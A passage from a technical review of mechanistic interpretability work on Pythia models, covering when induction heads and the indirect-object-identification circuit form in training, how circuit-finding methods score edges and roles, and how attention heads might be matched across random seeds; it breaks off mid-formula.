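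Both claims are only about attention, since Trott did not test what the heads write or whether later heads use it. Previous-token heads are also only half of the induction circuit. A model can have one for some time before an induction head learns to read its output, so seeds with similar previous-token heads may still differ in their induction heads. An induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head it reads. In seeds whose only strong previous-token head is in layer 4, the induction heads should therefore be in layer 5 or 6, while seeds with one in layer 3 could also have them in layer 4. The released 14M checkpoints would be enough to check this.

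### Nine seeds at every released checkpoint

*Start Making Sense(s)* covers the long gap after Trott's early checkpoints, but only for the 14M model and for a different kind of attention. Rivière and Trott used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the first word determines whether "lamb" means meat or an animal, and measured each head's attention from the noun to that word. They also tested how well the model's representations of the noun predicted people's judgments of whether two uses had related meanings.

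In all nine seeds, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human judgments changed sharply at similar checkpoints across seeds. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. In a separate test of word order, the probability of "wooden beam" relative to "beam wooden" changed abruptly at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

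Using all 154 checkpoints rules out a larger reorganization of this attention later in training, which Trott's sparse late checkpoints could have missed.

The agreement between the two studies on layers 3 and 4 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they used the same nine seeds and an ordinary previous-token head would also score high on these phrases, where the disambiguating word always comes just before the noun. In the main 14M run, Rivière and Trott checked for previous-token heads by inserting words before the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two leading heads kept attending to "friendly", while the other switched to the word just before the noun. They did not apply this control to the nine seeds, so some of the heads they found in those seeds may be the same previous-token heads that Trott had found.

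### Induction heads in runs with denser checkpoints

Chen and colleagues measured induction heads directly, in one run per size. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the original seeds and data order and saved checkpoints far more often than EleutherAI had. For each size, they chose a leading previous-token head, a leading induction head, and a stretch of training that covered each head's emergence. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

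| Size | Previous-token head | Steps analyzed | Induction head | Steps analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 2.2 | 0–1,199 | 3.3 | 1,000–1,999 |
| 31M | 3.0 | 0–1,099 | 4.3 | 0–1,199 |
| 70M | 3.3 | 0–899 | 4.3 | 0–999 |
| 160M | 4.10 | 0–699 | 5.10 | 0–799 |

At every size, the induction head is one layer after the previous-token head, and its window closes later, by 800 steps in 14M and by 100 steps in the other three models. The windows close earlier in larger models, in line with Trott's result for previous-token heads. The closing steps only approximate when the heads form, because some heads had developed further than others by then. At the end of one experiment, the 70M induction head scored 0.304, while the 160M head scored 0.508.

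These windows show which released checkpoints would be most useful for comparing seeds. In 14M, the main rise occurs between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In 160M, most of the rise is over by step 800, or about 1.7 billion tokens, so the informative checkpoints are steps 512 and 1,000. One run per size cannot show whether other seeds follow the same schedule.

### Agreement between the seeds' answers

Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds by their behaviour. For each checkpoint they took the models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a new seed agreed with the original run, using Cohen's κ:

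κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and q is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With four options chosen equally often, q is 0.25, so a κ of 0.7 means two models give the same answer to 77.5% of the questions, and a κ of 0.5 means 62.5%.

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at κ ≈ 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there to the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run with its own final checkpoint, and agreement at step 1,000 was only about 0.5. So a model at step 1,000 answered more like the original run at the same step than like its own final checkpoint.

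κ compares answers and contains no information about heads, so this peak does not show that all seeds acquire the same induction heads at that moment. Van der Wal and colleagues do connect step 1,000 with induction, but they infer this from Olsson and colleagues' figure of 2.5 billion tokens and from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who saw several circuits emerge in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

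Models can also agree for simpler reasons. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that early in training, language models rely mainly on how common each token is, and only later on context. Ten seeds that all favour the answer with the most common words would agree closely even if they shared no other circuit. As they learn more, they can become more accurate but make different mistakes, which would lower κ. The peak supports the idea that seeds pass through a common early stage, but it would probably look much the same if their induction heads had formed a few hundred steps apart.

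### What may fix the timing

If seeds do form induction heads at similar times, the cause could be the mechanism itself, or the text or training schedule that all seeds share. Small artificial models provide the clearest evidence on the mechanism.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images. Each sequence showed two images with randomly assigned labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The models soon learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gives 50% accuracy, and then made no progress for a long time. When induction heads formed, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

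To explain the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state throughout training and let the rest learn. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: a previous-token head that finds and writes the preceding item, the match between the induction head's queries and keys, and the copying of the label to the output. When the model had only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly. When it had only matching to learn, it also improved without the long plateau.

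A simplified version of their toy equation shows why the combination is slow to learn. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If a is still 0.1 but b and c have reached 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times faster. Each part therefore grows slowly while the others are weak, and all three improve quickly once they have strengthened.

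In this toy system, weaker starting values mean a longer plateau, so initial weights should affect when induction begins. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Each head learned the task on its own, but at a different time, and the full model learned sooner than it did with a single head. If the fastest head largely determines when induction begins, models with more heads should start earlier and vary less from seed to seed. This prediction is inferred from one artificial setting, and the single-head runs all began from the same initial weights, so they did not compare seeds. The prediction does fit the earlier onsets in larger Pythia models.

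The data mattered too. Adding more image classes delayed the matching part, while adding more possible labels delayed the copying part. Chen and colleagues looked for the same kind of effect in natural text, by estimating how much each training sequence contributed to an induction head. Their estimate for a sequence z is

−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the model's loss on the sequence, f is the head's copying score and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Restricted to the head's own weights, this approximates how much the copying score would change if z counted slightly more in training. The sequences with the highest estimates were full of repetition, including XML, computer code, LaTeX and strings of nonsense.

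Chen and colleagues then tested the estimates by retraining. When they removed the influence of the top-ranked sequences, up to 10% of those in the window, the induction head formed later or more weakly. When they inserted extra copies, it formed sooner. Removing or inserting random sequences made almost no difference. They also built a control that matched the selected text's repeated word pairs and triples, and it had a smaller effect than the selected text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), whom they cite, link the formation of induction heads to word-pair statistics, but the control result suggests that this kind of repetition is only part of the explanation.

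The altered runs still ended with similar induction scores, so the selected text affected how quickly induction heads formed more than the scores they reached. The influential sequences were spread evenly over the training steps. When Chen and colleagues swapped sequences into steps 1,400 to 1,500, those from steps 1,000 to 1,100 worked about as well as those from steps 1,900 to 2,000. The induction score kept rising even when they ignored 95% of the sequences in that window.

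This makes it unlikely that batch differences alone would shift the onset much between seeds. The 14M window contains 1,024,000 sequences. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being influential, a seed would see 102,400 such sequences on average, with a standard deviation of about 300, or 0.3%. Chen and colleagues had to remove or duplicate nearly the whole influential group to shift the curve visibly. The calculation is rough, since a few sequences have far more influence than the rest, but it is a reason to expect similar timing across reshuffled versions of the same text. It does not account for differences in initial weights, which Chen and colleagues never varied. Their check for stability across random seeds tested the effect of randomness in computing the estimates and involved no new training runs.

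The retraining experiments also suggest a way to check an onset without scoring any heads. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its average loss over the first 50, so a more negative number means the model makes better use of context. Delaying the induction heads weakened in-context learning, and accelerating them strengthened it. One could plot this number for each seed and see whether it falls when the induction scores rise. The two measures might not change together, because removing repetitive text may also affect other heads that use context, and Chen and colleagues accept that such confounders are possible. Trott notes that researchers disagree about how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning, and cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025) among others.

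Changing the data also affected which heads performed induction, at least in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-14M, the interventions moved individual heads' induction scores by no more than about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In 160M, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26, after which it no longer behaved as an induction head. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a role among redundant heads, though they present this as a preliminary observation. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports a related change over time in 14M, where ablating one head harmed disambiguation more early in training and ablating another harmed it more later.

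Tracing the strongest induction head in a finished model back through earlier checkpoints can give too late a date for when the model learned induction. If a different head performed induction first and was later replaced, this method would date the replacement, possibly thousands of steps after the model had learned induction. Taking the highest induction score across all heads at each checkpoint avoids this error, and keeping every head's score shows whether a replacement took place.

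## Finding the indirect-object-identification circuit and following it through training

Induction heads can be scored one at a time on random text, but the roles in the IOI circuit depend on one another, so following the circuit through training means finding it again at each checkpoint. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for the original Pythia models, with one run per size, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. The models and checkpoints they covered vary by measurement.

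| Measurement | Models | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference on the IOI task | 70M to 12B | Throughout training |
| Circuit found by an automatic search | 70M to 2.8B | All 154 |
| Scores of individual heads | 160M | Throughout training |
| Dependence of each role on the one before it | 160M to 2.8B | Once every role has appeared: all checkpoints at 160M, about a third in larger models |

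### From prompts to a list of components

Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences from the generator that Wang and colleagues wrote for GPT-2 small. Larger sets did not give significantly better results. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted version that differs by one name. In the John and Mary sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". They again measured success by the logit difference, counting "Mary" as correct for both prompts.

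One could find the circuit by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the corrupted prompt and measuring the logit difference, much as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. The connections, or edges, run from each head or MLP to every later one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Testing each edge separately at 154 checkpoints of several models would take far too long.

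Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed a faster estimate, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It scores the edge from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥ L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, ..., m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and x and x′ are the two prompts' token embeddings. L is the loss, defined as the negative of the logit difference, and ∇ᵥ L is its gradient with respect to the input of v. The first factor is how much corruption changes u's output. The second is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in v's input, averaged over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings. Their product estimates how much the loss would rise if the edge carried u's corrupted output.

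The averaging corrects a flaw in an older method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which takes the gradient on the clean prompt alone. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with the signal an edge carries until the signal reaches 1, then levels off. If the signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With m = 5, and a signal that changes linearly with the blend, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the signal's change of 3 gives a score of 0.6, which is still too low but closer to the true effect of 1.

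Hanna and colleagues recommend m = 5 because more steps barely improved the circuits they found. The method then takes a handful of passes through the model, regardless of how many edges the model has.

The search for a circuit starts at the logits. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Using absolute scores keeps components that hurt performance, which are also part of how the model behaves. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carries the corrupted signal. They used binary search on the number of edges, from one to 5% of the total. For GPT-2 small, the upper limit would be 1,624 edges, and the search would need about 11 tests.

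Binary search assumes that a larger circuit never does worse than a smaller one. But adding an edge that hurts performance can drop a passing circuit below 80%, so the search may not find the smallest circuit that passes. Testing a few sizes just below the result would help check for this.

Anyone repeating the search also has to decide what 80% means. Hanna and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as

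(M − b′) / (b − b′)

where M is the circuit's logit difference, and b and b′ are the full model's logit differences on clean and corrupted prompts. Their own corrupted prompts replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves GPT-2 small nearly indifferent between "John" and "Mary": b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03. A circuit that keeps 80% of the clean logit difference then also has a faithfulness of about 0.8. Swapping the names, as in the Pythia study, might instead make b′ about −3.80. In that case, 80% of the clean logit difference is 3.04, but a faithfulness of 0.8 requires only 2.28, or 60% of it. The two readings would produce circuits of different sizes, and every seed needs the same one.

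A replication also needs a rule for checkpoints where no circuit within the 5% limit is faithful enough to pass. This could well happen, because when Hanna and colleagues scored edges by logit difference, the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small levelled off at about 0.6.

### Path patching and the tests for each role

The search identifies components and the connections between them, but not what each component does. To assign roles, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which was also used to identify the GPT-2 small circuit. Path patching measures how much a sender head affects the model's answer through one or more chosen receivers.

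1. Run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the altered prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Save the resulting activations of the receivers.
3. Run the original prompt once more with those saved activations in the receivers, and let everything after them respond.
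4. Record the change in logit difference, and average it over many pairs of prompts.

Step 2 holds only the attention heads fixed, so the sender's signal can still reach the receivers through MLPs. As in GPT-2 small, the analysis works backwards from the logits to the name-movers and then to the S-inhibition heads, treating each as the receivers in turn. At each stage, a head that has an effect must also pass a test of its role.

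| Role | Receiver | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Logits | Copy score above 10% |
| Copy suppression | Logits | Copy-suppression score above 10% |
| S-inhibition | Name-movers | Removing its information about position lowers the logit difference and moves the name-movers' attention from the indirect object to the subject |
| Induction or duplicate-token | S-inhibition heads | Above-average attention score on repeated tokens, then a check of the attention pattern by eye |

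The copy score measures how often a head would copy a name if it attended only to that name. The calculation passes the residual stream at the name, taken after the first MLP, through the head's V and O matrices and converts the result into logits. The score is the share of cases in which the same name is among the top five tokens. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 10% cutoff is far above chance, but it is much lower than the scores of GPT-2 small's name-movers, which copied names more than 95% of the time.

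The copy-suppression score comes from McDougall and colleagues (2023). It measures how much of a head's effect survives when the head can do nothing except suppress tokens. At each position, the test keeps only the head's responses to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is most inclined to predict next. From each response it keeps only the part that lowers that token's own logit, and it replaces the rest of the head's output with averages. The score is

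1 − D(suppression only) / D(ablated)

where each D is the average distance (KL divergence) between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. If ablating the whole head shifts the predictions by 0.10 and keeping only suppression leaves a shift of 0.06, the score is 40%.

The published thresholds have two problems. First, the plot of copy-suppression scores for Pythia-160M has an axis labelled only up to 0.006, far below the stated threshold of 10%. The plot may use a different scale, but until someone recomputes the scores, the threshold can't be applied to other seeds with confidence. Second, the main text's rule includes a head only if ablating it lowers the logit difference. Taken literally, this would exclude every head that works against the correct answer, but the final circuit includes two. The appendix gives a more workable rule based on the absolute size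 of each effect.

### The final circuit in Pythia-160M

The table compares the 14 heads in the circuit at the end of training with the layers where heads have the same roles in GPT-2 small.

| Role | Heads in Pythia-160M | Layers with this role in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.6 | 2 and 4 |
| Duplicate-token | None | 0 and 3 |
| Induction | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 | 5 and 6 |
| S-inhibition | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 | 7 and 8 |
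| Name-mover | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 | 9 and 10 |
| Negative name-mover | 9.1 | 10 and 11 |
| Copy suppression that helps | 8.9 | None |
| Copy suppression that hurts | 9.5 | 10 and 11 (the negative name-movers) |

The roles come in the same order in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, but several begin one layer earlier in Pythia-160M. Head 7.9 does S-inhibition in both models, but this match is a coincidence. Head 10.7 is a name-mover in Pythia-160M and a negative name-mover in GPT-2 small.

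Head 8.9 is the clearest difference in mechanism between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression lowers the score of the correct name. In Pythia-160M, both names are already strong candidates before head 8.9 acts, and the head lowers the score of the name that has occurred more often. That is the wrong name, so the suppression helps. The name-movers raise the score of "Mary", and head 8.9 lowers the score of "John". The S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers but not head 8.9.

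Pythia-160M also has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, so the S-inhibition heads depend on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Larger Pythia models have both duplicate-token and induction heads in their circuits. Tigges and colleagues list no backup name-movers for Pythia-160M either, but the model may still have them, because they can be detected only after the main name-movers are ablated, and the procedure does not test for them that way.

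The paper gives head 4.6 conflicting labels. The main text describes it as a name-mover that acquired the role after 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion, while the diagram of the final circuit lists it as an induction head. The appendices don't mention the head.

Both labels could be correct, because the diagram shows the circuit at 300 billion tokens, long after the head had stopped behaving as a name-mover. But the tests make it more likely that head 4.6 was never a full name-mover. The copy score measures only what a head writes, and induction heads copy too. In the final circuit, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 6 and 7, so they cannot influence where a head in layer 4 attends. Head 4.6 could also have lost its ability to copy and still counted as an induction head, because the circuit analysis tests induction heads only on where they attend. Path patching from head 4.6 to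 the logits at around 10 billion tokens would show whether it ever moved names itself.

The label of head 2.6 is also in doubt. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an automated research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each of the 14 heads does. The agent's experiments did not consistently show head 2.6 attending to the previous token. The researchers then measured the head directly on 150 examples from the Pile, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

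This casts doubt on "previous-token head" as a general description of the head. It casts less doubt on the head's role in the IOI circuit, because a head might attend to the previous token in IOI prompts and do other things in ordinary text. Head 4.10 is at least one stronger candidate for the general description, since Chen and colleagues picked it as a leading previous-token head when they retrained Pythia-160M. But head 4.10 cannot supply previous-token information to the two induction heads in layer 4, which need a source in an earlier layer.

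Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same role are interchangeable. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key matrices, then separately the value and output matrices, and measured how much each swap changed the model's next-token predictions on 40 IOI prompts. They used the average change as a distance between the two heads. If heads with the same label do the same job, the distances within a role should be smaller than those between roles. The silhouette score expresses this for each head as

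(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance from others with its role, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group.

The average silhouette score was 0.10 for the published roles in Pythia-160M, 0.21 for those in GPT-2 small, and −0.24 for random groups of heads in Pythia-160M. So the roles reflect something about how the heads work, but the groups are loose. Part of the low score probably comes from four of the seven roles having only one head, since a head alone in its group normally gets a score of 0.

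Haklay and colleagues also compared groupings that their automated systems proposed in different runs. For GPT-2 small, groupings closer to the published roles had higher silhouette scores (rank correlation 0.74). For Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The Pythia labels therefore need more checking than the GPT-2 ones before anyone uses them as a reference for other seeds.

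### Which sizes learn the task, and when

Pythia-70M is the only tested model that fails to learn IOI. The models from 160M to 12B all reach roughly the same logit difference by the end of training. Those from 410M to 2.8B learn fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models have learning curves more like that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues also found on other tasks that increasing model size beyond a certain point did not speed up learning.

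To see whether the ceiling comes from particular heads, they scored every head in the circuit at each checkpoint, summed the scores for each role, and rescaled each curve. Name-mover behaviour appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens in every model, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression appeared over the same period, but how quickly and strongly it developed varied more between models. Induction heads mostly appeared slightly earlier, soon after 2 billion tokens.

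In Pythia, 2 to 8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 954 to 3,815. Only the checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 fall in that range, so the models agree to within a few checkpoints at best. The curves could also jump when the search adds or drops a head whose behaviour has not changed, because the sum includes only heads in the circuit. Scoring all heads as well would show whether this happens.

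Dahiya and Blondin saw a jump in head 8.9, the helpful copy-suppression head, between 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, which fits this timing. Their work adds detail about how Pythia-160M first learns IOI but can't show whether the circuit remains stable afterwards.

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the new heads cause the rise in performance, because the heads contribute most to the answer and appear at about the right time. That is plausible, but timing alone can't rule out that something else, such as the MLPs or the S-inhibition signal, improves between the same checkpoints. Ablating the name-movers and copy-suppression heads during the rise would test this more directly.

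### How roles move between heads

Individual heads in Pythia-160M continue to change after the circuit has formed. Tigges and colleagues followed up to five of the highest-scoring heads for each role and found that heads often lost a role while others took it up. For instance, head 4.6 had a high copying score for about 26 billion tokens of training before the score suddenly dropped.

The best-documented case of one head taking over from another is outside the IOI circuit. Successor heads make the model more likely to output the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11", and help it complete a range of years. Head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training, then lost this behaviour towards the end just as head 11.0 gained it. Performance on the task stayed level. For name-movers, the published account includes the head that lost the behaviour but no particular replacement,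 so it is weaker evidence of a takeover.

A score can also change without much effect on the task. The copy score of a head depends on its weights and says nothing about how much the model relies on it. To measure reliance, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to ask how much of the effect on a receiver comes from the expected kinds of heads:

ratio = Σ |effect of heads with the expected role| / Σ |effect of all heads that feed the receiver|

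They calculated this for three links in the circuit.

| Link | Heads counted in the numerator |
|---|---|
| Into the logits | Name-movers, negative name-movers and copy-suppression heads |
| Into the name-movers | S-inhibition heads |
| Into the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads |

The ratio for the logits stayed above 70% in all models from 160M to 2.8B, and the other two were generally above 50%. None of the three ratios shifted suddenly when individual heads changed roles. In the final Pythia-160M circuit, the logit ratio comes from seven of the model's 144 heads, or about 5%. Seven heads picked at random would be very unlikely to produce 70% of the effect, so this is good evidence that the expected kinds of heads account for most of the last step.

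The ratio for the S-inhibition heads is harder to interpret, because any head with an above-average attention score and a plausible pattern counts. If a third of the heads that feed S-inhibition passed this test by chance, and all had equal effects, the ratio would already be 33%. Repeating the calculation with random sets of heads of the same size would provide a baseline.

All three ratios can also stay the same while the mechanism changes. Suppose name-movers contribute 3 points of logit difference, copy-suppression heads contribute 1, and all other heads contribute 1. The ratio is 80%. If the name-movers later contribute 1 point and the copy-suppression heads 3, the ratio is still 80%, but the model now gets most of its answer by suppressing the wrong name instead of copying the right one. Because the ratio uses absolute values, a helpful copy-suppression head could also become harmful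 without changing it. A model could also switch from induction heads to duplicate-token heads without changing the ratio for S-inhibition. Reporting each role separately, with the sign of its effect, would reveal these changes and require no new experiments.

### How much the circuit changes between checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits from the automatic search as sets of components, without considering roles. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either:

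J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 20 components that share 18 of them have a similarity of 18/22, or 0.82. They compared each checkpoint's circuit with those at earlier checkpoints to obtain a value xₜ, then smoothed it to bring out longer trends:

x̂ₜ = 0.5 xₜ₋₁ + 0.5 xₜ

As printed, the formula averages only two neighbouring values. The accompanying text describes an exponentially weighted average over the full history, which would need the previous smoothed value, x̂ₜ₋₁, on the right-hand side. The two versions differ in how long a disturbance lasts. If similarity is 0.8 at every checkpoint except one, where it drops to 0.4, the printed formula gives 0.6 at the drop and at the next checkpoint, then returns to 0.8. The exponential version gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and then values gradually approaching 0.8.

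Larger models had higher smoothed similarity and fewer sharp drops, while 70M and 160M were the most volatile. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models form more stable circuits. They may be right, but circuit size is a simpler explanation. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components (the correlation was 0.72 for IOI), and replacing a few components lowers similarity less in a larger circuit. If k of n components are replaced, the similarity is (n − k)/(n + k), so replacing two gives 0.82 when n is 20 but 0.96 when n is 100. Tigges and colleagues also report that more heads share the same role in larger models, so losing any one of them should affect task performance less.

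This explanation works only if the number of replacements grows more slowly than the circuit. If both models replace a tenth of their components, their similarity is the same. Publishing the number of replacements alongside the similarity would distinguish the two explanations. The comparison should exclude the IOI result for 70M, because that model never learns the task and so its circuit has little behaviour to explain.

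The circuits also became more like the final circuit as training went on, though with many fluctuations. Some upward trend is inevitable, since the last checkpoint matches itself perfectly and the weights change less as the learning rate falls. When Tigges and colleagues compared edges weighted by importance, the similarity changed more smoothly and stayed high towards the end. This suggests that many of the components that enter and leave the circuits are minor.

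Component overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits work the same way. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25 between the circuits for any two of their tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching a capital city to its country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

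The same test would work between checkpoints of a single run, where a given index refers to the same head throughout. One could apply the circuit found at step 20,000 to the weights at step 100,000 and measure how much of the logit difference it preserves. If it preserved most of the difference, the changes in circuit membership would be mostly unimportant.

### Does the algorithm survive changes in its parts?

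Tigges and colleagues conclude that the IOI algorithm stays the same even when different heads carry it out. Their evidence supports this well at the level they tested. From the time the circuit forms to the end of training, the answer comes mostly from name-movers and copy-suppression heads. The name-movers depend on S-inhibition heads, which in turn depend on heads that detect repetition. They checked this at every Pythia-160M checkpoint after the circuit formed, so a long interruption in this pattern is very unlikely.

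However, the ratios support a narrower claim than "the algorithm does not change". They suggest that the broad division of labour lasts once it has formed, while the heads in each role, and possibly their relative importance, change. The ratios begin only when all the roles are present, so they leave out the earlier period when the model ranks the wrong name higher. They measure dependence between classes of heads chosen in advance from the finished circuit, not the balance within each class. They also don't cover the link from previous-token heads to induction heads, which involves the doubtful head 2.6.

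IOI may also be an easy case. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms. If a task has only a few good solutions, training would tend to return a model to the same one whenever a head changed.

This evidence concerns stability over training and across model sizes, but it doesn't compare seeds. The sizes are not independent repetitions, because every original Pythia model saw the same text in the same order. The similar timing of name-movers could therefore come partly from the shared sequence of training batches, which PolyPythias changes. The models do have different initial weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes, so the presence of the same broad circuit in all of them is some reason to expect it in a new seed, though this remains an inference.

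Pythia-160M may lack duplicate-token heads because it is small or because of the particular seed that EleutherAI used, and one run per size is not enough to tell which. Looking for these heads in the nine other 160M runs would help. This should take little compute, since Tigges and colleagues estimate that their whole study, with four tasks and models of up to 12 billion parameters, needed at most a month on eight A40 GPUs.

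## Matching attention heads between seeds

The IOI circuit in the original Pythia-160M has 14 heads. We can compare it with the circuit from another checkpoint of the same run by counting the heads that appear in both, but this count is almost meaningless when the other circuit comes from a different seed.

Two unrelated choices of 14 heads out of 144 share 14 × 14 / 144, or about 1.4 heads, on average. That is a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. Now suppose the second seed has exactly the same circuit, with the same number of heads in every layer, and differs only in the arbitrary order of heads within each layer. Pythia-160M's circuit has one head in each of layers 2, 5, 6 and 10, two in each of layers 4 and 7, and three in each of layers 8 and 9. The expected number of shared heads is then

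(4 × 1² + 2 × 2² + 2 × 3²) / 12 = 2.5

which is a similarity of about 0.10. Perfect preservation and no relation at all therefore differ by about one head. A perfectly preserved circuit would share one head or none about 23% of the time.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that copy the repeated name early in training, when both the released Pythia-160M and their separately trained 160M model favour the wrong answer. They selected 21 heads in the released model and 12 in the other. The two sets share heads 8.2 and 11.11, and chance alone would give 1.75 shared heads on average. Yet both sets passed the same test of function. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name in both models.

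### Properties that can pair two heads

The most direct way to match heads is to run the same role test on every head in both seeds and pair the heads that pass. The tests that Tigges and colleagues applied to Pythia-160M would work. However, they can only find roles that somebody has already defined, and most of the IOI roles come from a single GPT-2 model. If a seed solved the task with a new kind of head, the tests would show that a role was missing but not what had replaced it. Borderline heads may also pass in one seed and fail in another.

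Layer depth alone cannot identify a head's counterpart in another seed, because each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads. Searching only the same layer narrows the candidates, but it assumes that counterparts occur at the same depth, which a seed study should test. In Trott's 14M runs, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, so a same-layer search would often have paired it with the wrong head.

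Comparing attention patterns on the same prompts can match heads whose role is unknown, but it ignores what the heads write. In Pythia-160M, the S-inhibition heads and the copy-suppression head 8.9 all attend from the final "to" to the second "John", so this method could easily pair an S-inhibition head with a copy-suppression head. It could also pair a name-mover with a negative name-mover, since both attend to "Mary".

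Matching heads by their connections would separate these cases. Path patching identifies S-inhibition heads by their effect on the answer through the name-movers, and head 8.9 has its effect elsewhere. But each match depends on the one before it, so if we pick the wrong name-movers in a new seed, we will also pick the wrong heads feeding into them. Path patching also misses backup heads, which have little effect while the main heads are working.

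Because the methods fail in different ways, agreement between them is better evidence of a match than a high score on any one. For IOI, it makes sense to assign roles to heads based on their connections and role tests, check those assignments against attention on IOI prompts, and report depth without requiring matched heads to have the same depth.

### Best match and one-to-one match

A similarity score for every pair of heads still has to be turned into matches. The scores below are invented.

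| | Seed B, head 1 | Seed B, head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A, head 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Seed A, head 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Best matching pairs each head in seed A with its most similar head in seed B. Here, both heads in seed A match head 1 in seed B, with an average score of 0.85. Matching from seed B to seed A gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.70, so the result depends on which seed comes first.

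In one-to-one matching, each head has only one partner, and the best pairing is the one with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently for any number of heads. The diagonal pairing totals 1.2 and the other totals 1.3, so the second is the match, with an average of 0.65 per pair.

Best matching doesn't show that seed B lacks a close second copy of this kind of head. One-to-one matching can instead understate the similarity between seeds. If two heads in seed B split the work of one head in seed A, one of the two must be left unmatched or matched poorly. In the example, one-to-one matching also separates the two most similar heads to raise the total score. A seed study could report both averages and leave a head unmatched if its best score is no higher than unrelated heads usually reach.

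### Attention patterns across retrained models

Bali and colleagues ran the largest study of this question in GPT-style models. They trained 26 configurations with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. Some had MLPs and some had only attention. Half used the Adam optimizer and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training). They retrained each configuration with up to 8 layers 50 times and each 12-layer configuration 5 times. They trained the smaller models on 2 billion tokens of the C4 web corpus, and the 12-layer models, which have the GPT-2 small design, on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

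They calculated the stability of a head h in one run, the anchor, as follows.

1. Run the anchor and another run on the same prompt, and record the attention matrix of h and of each head g in the same layer of the other run.
2. Flatten each matrix into a long vector and take the cosine similarity between h and g. This is 1 if the two patterns are proportional and 0 if they never attend to the same place.
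3. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
4. Keep the highest average among all the heads g in that layer.
5. Repeat for every other run, and average the results.

In symbols, with N runs and anchor m,

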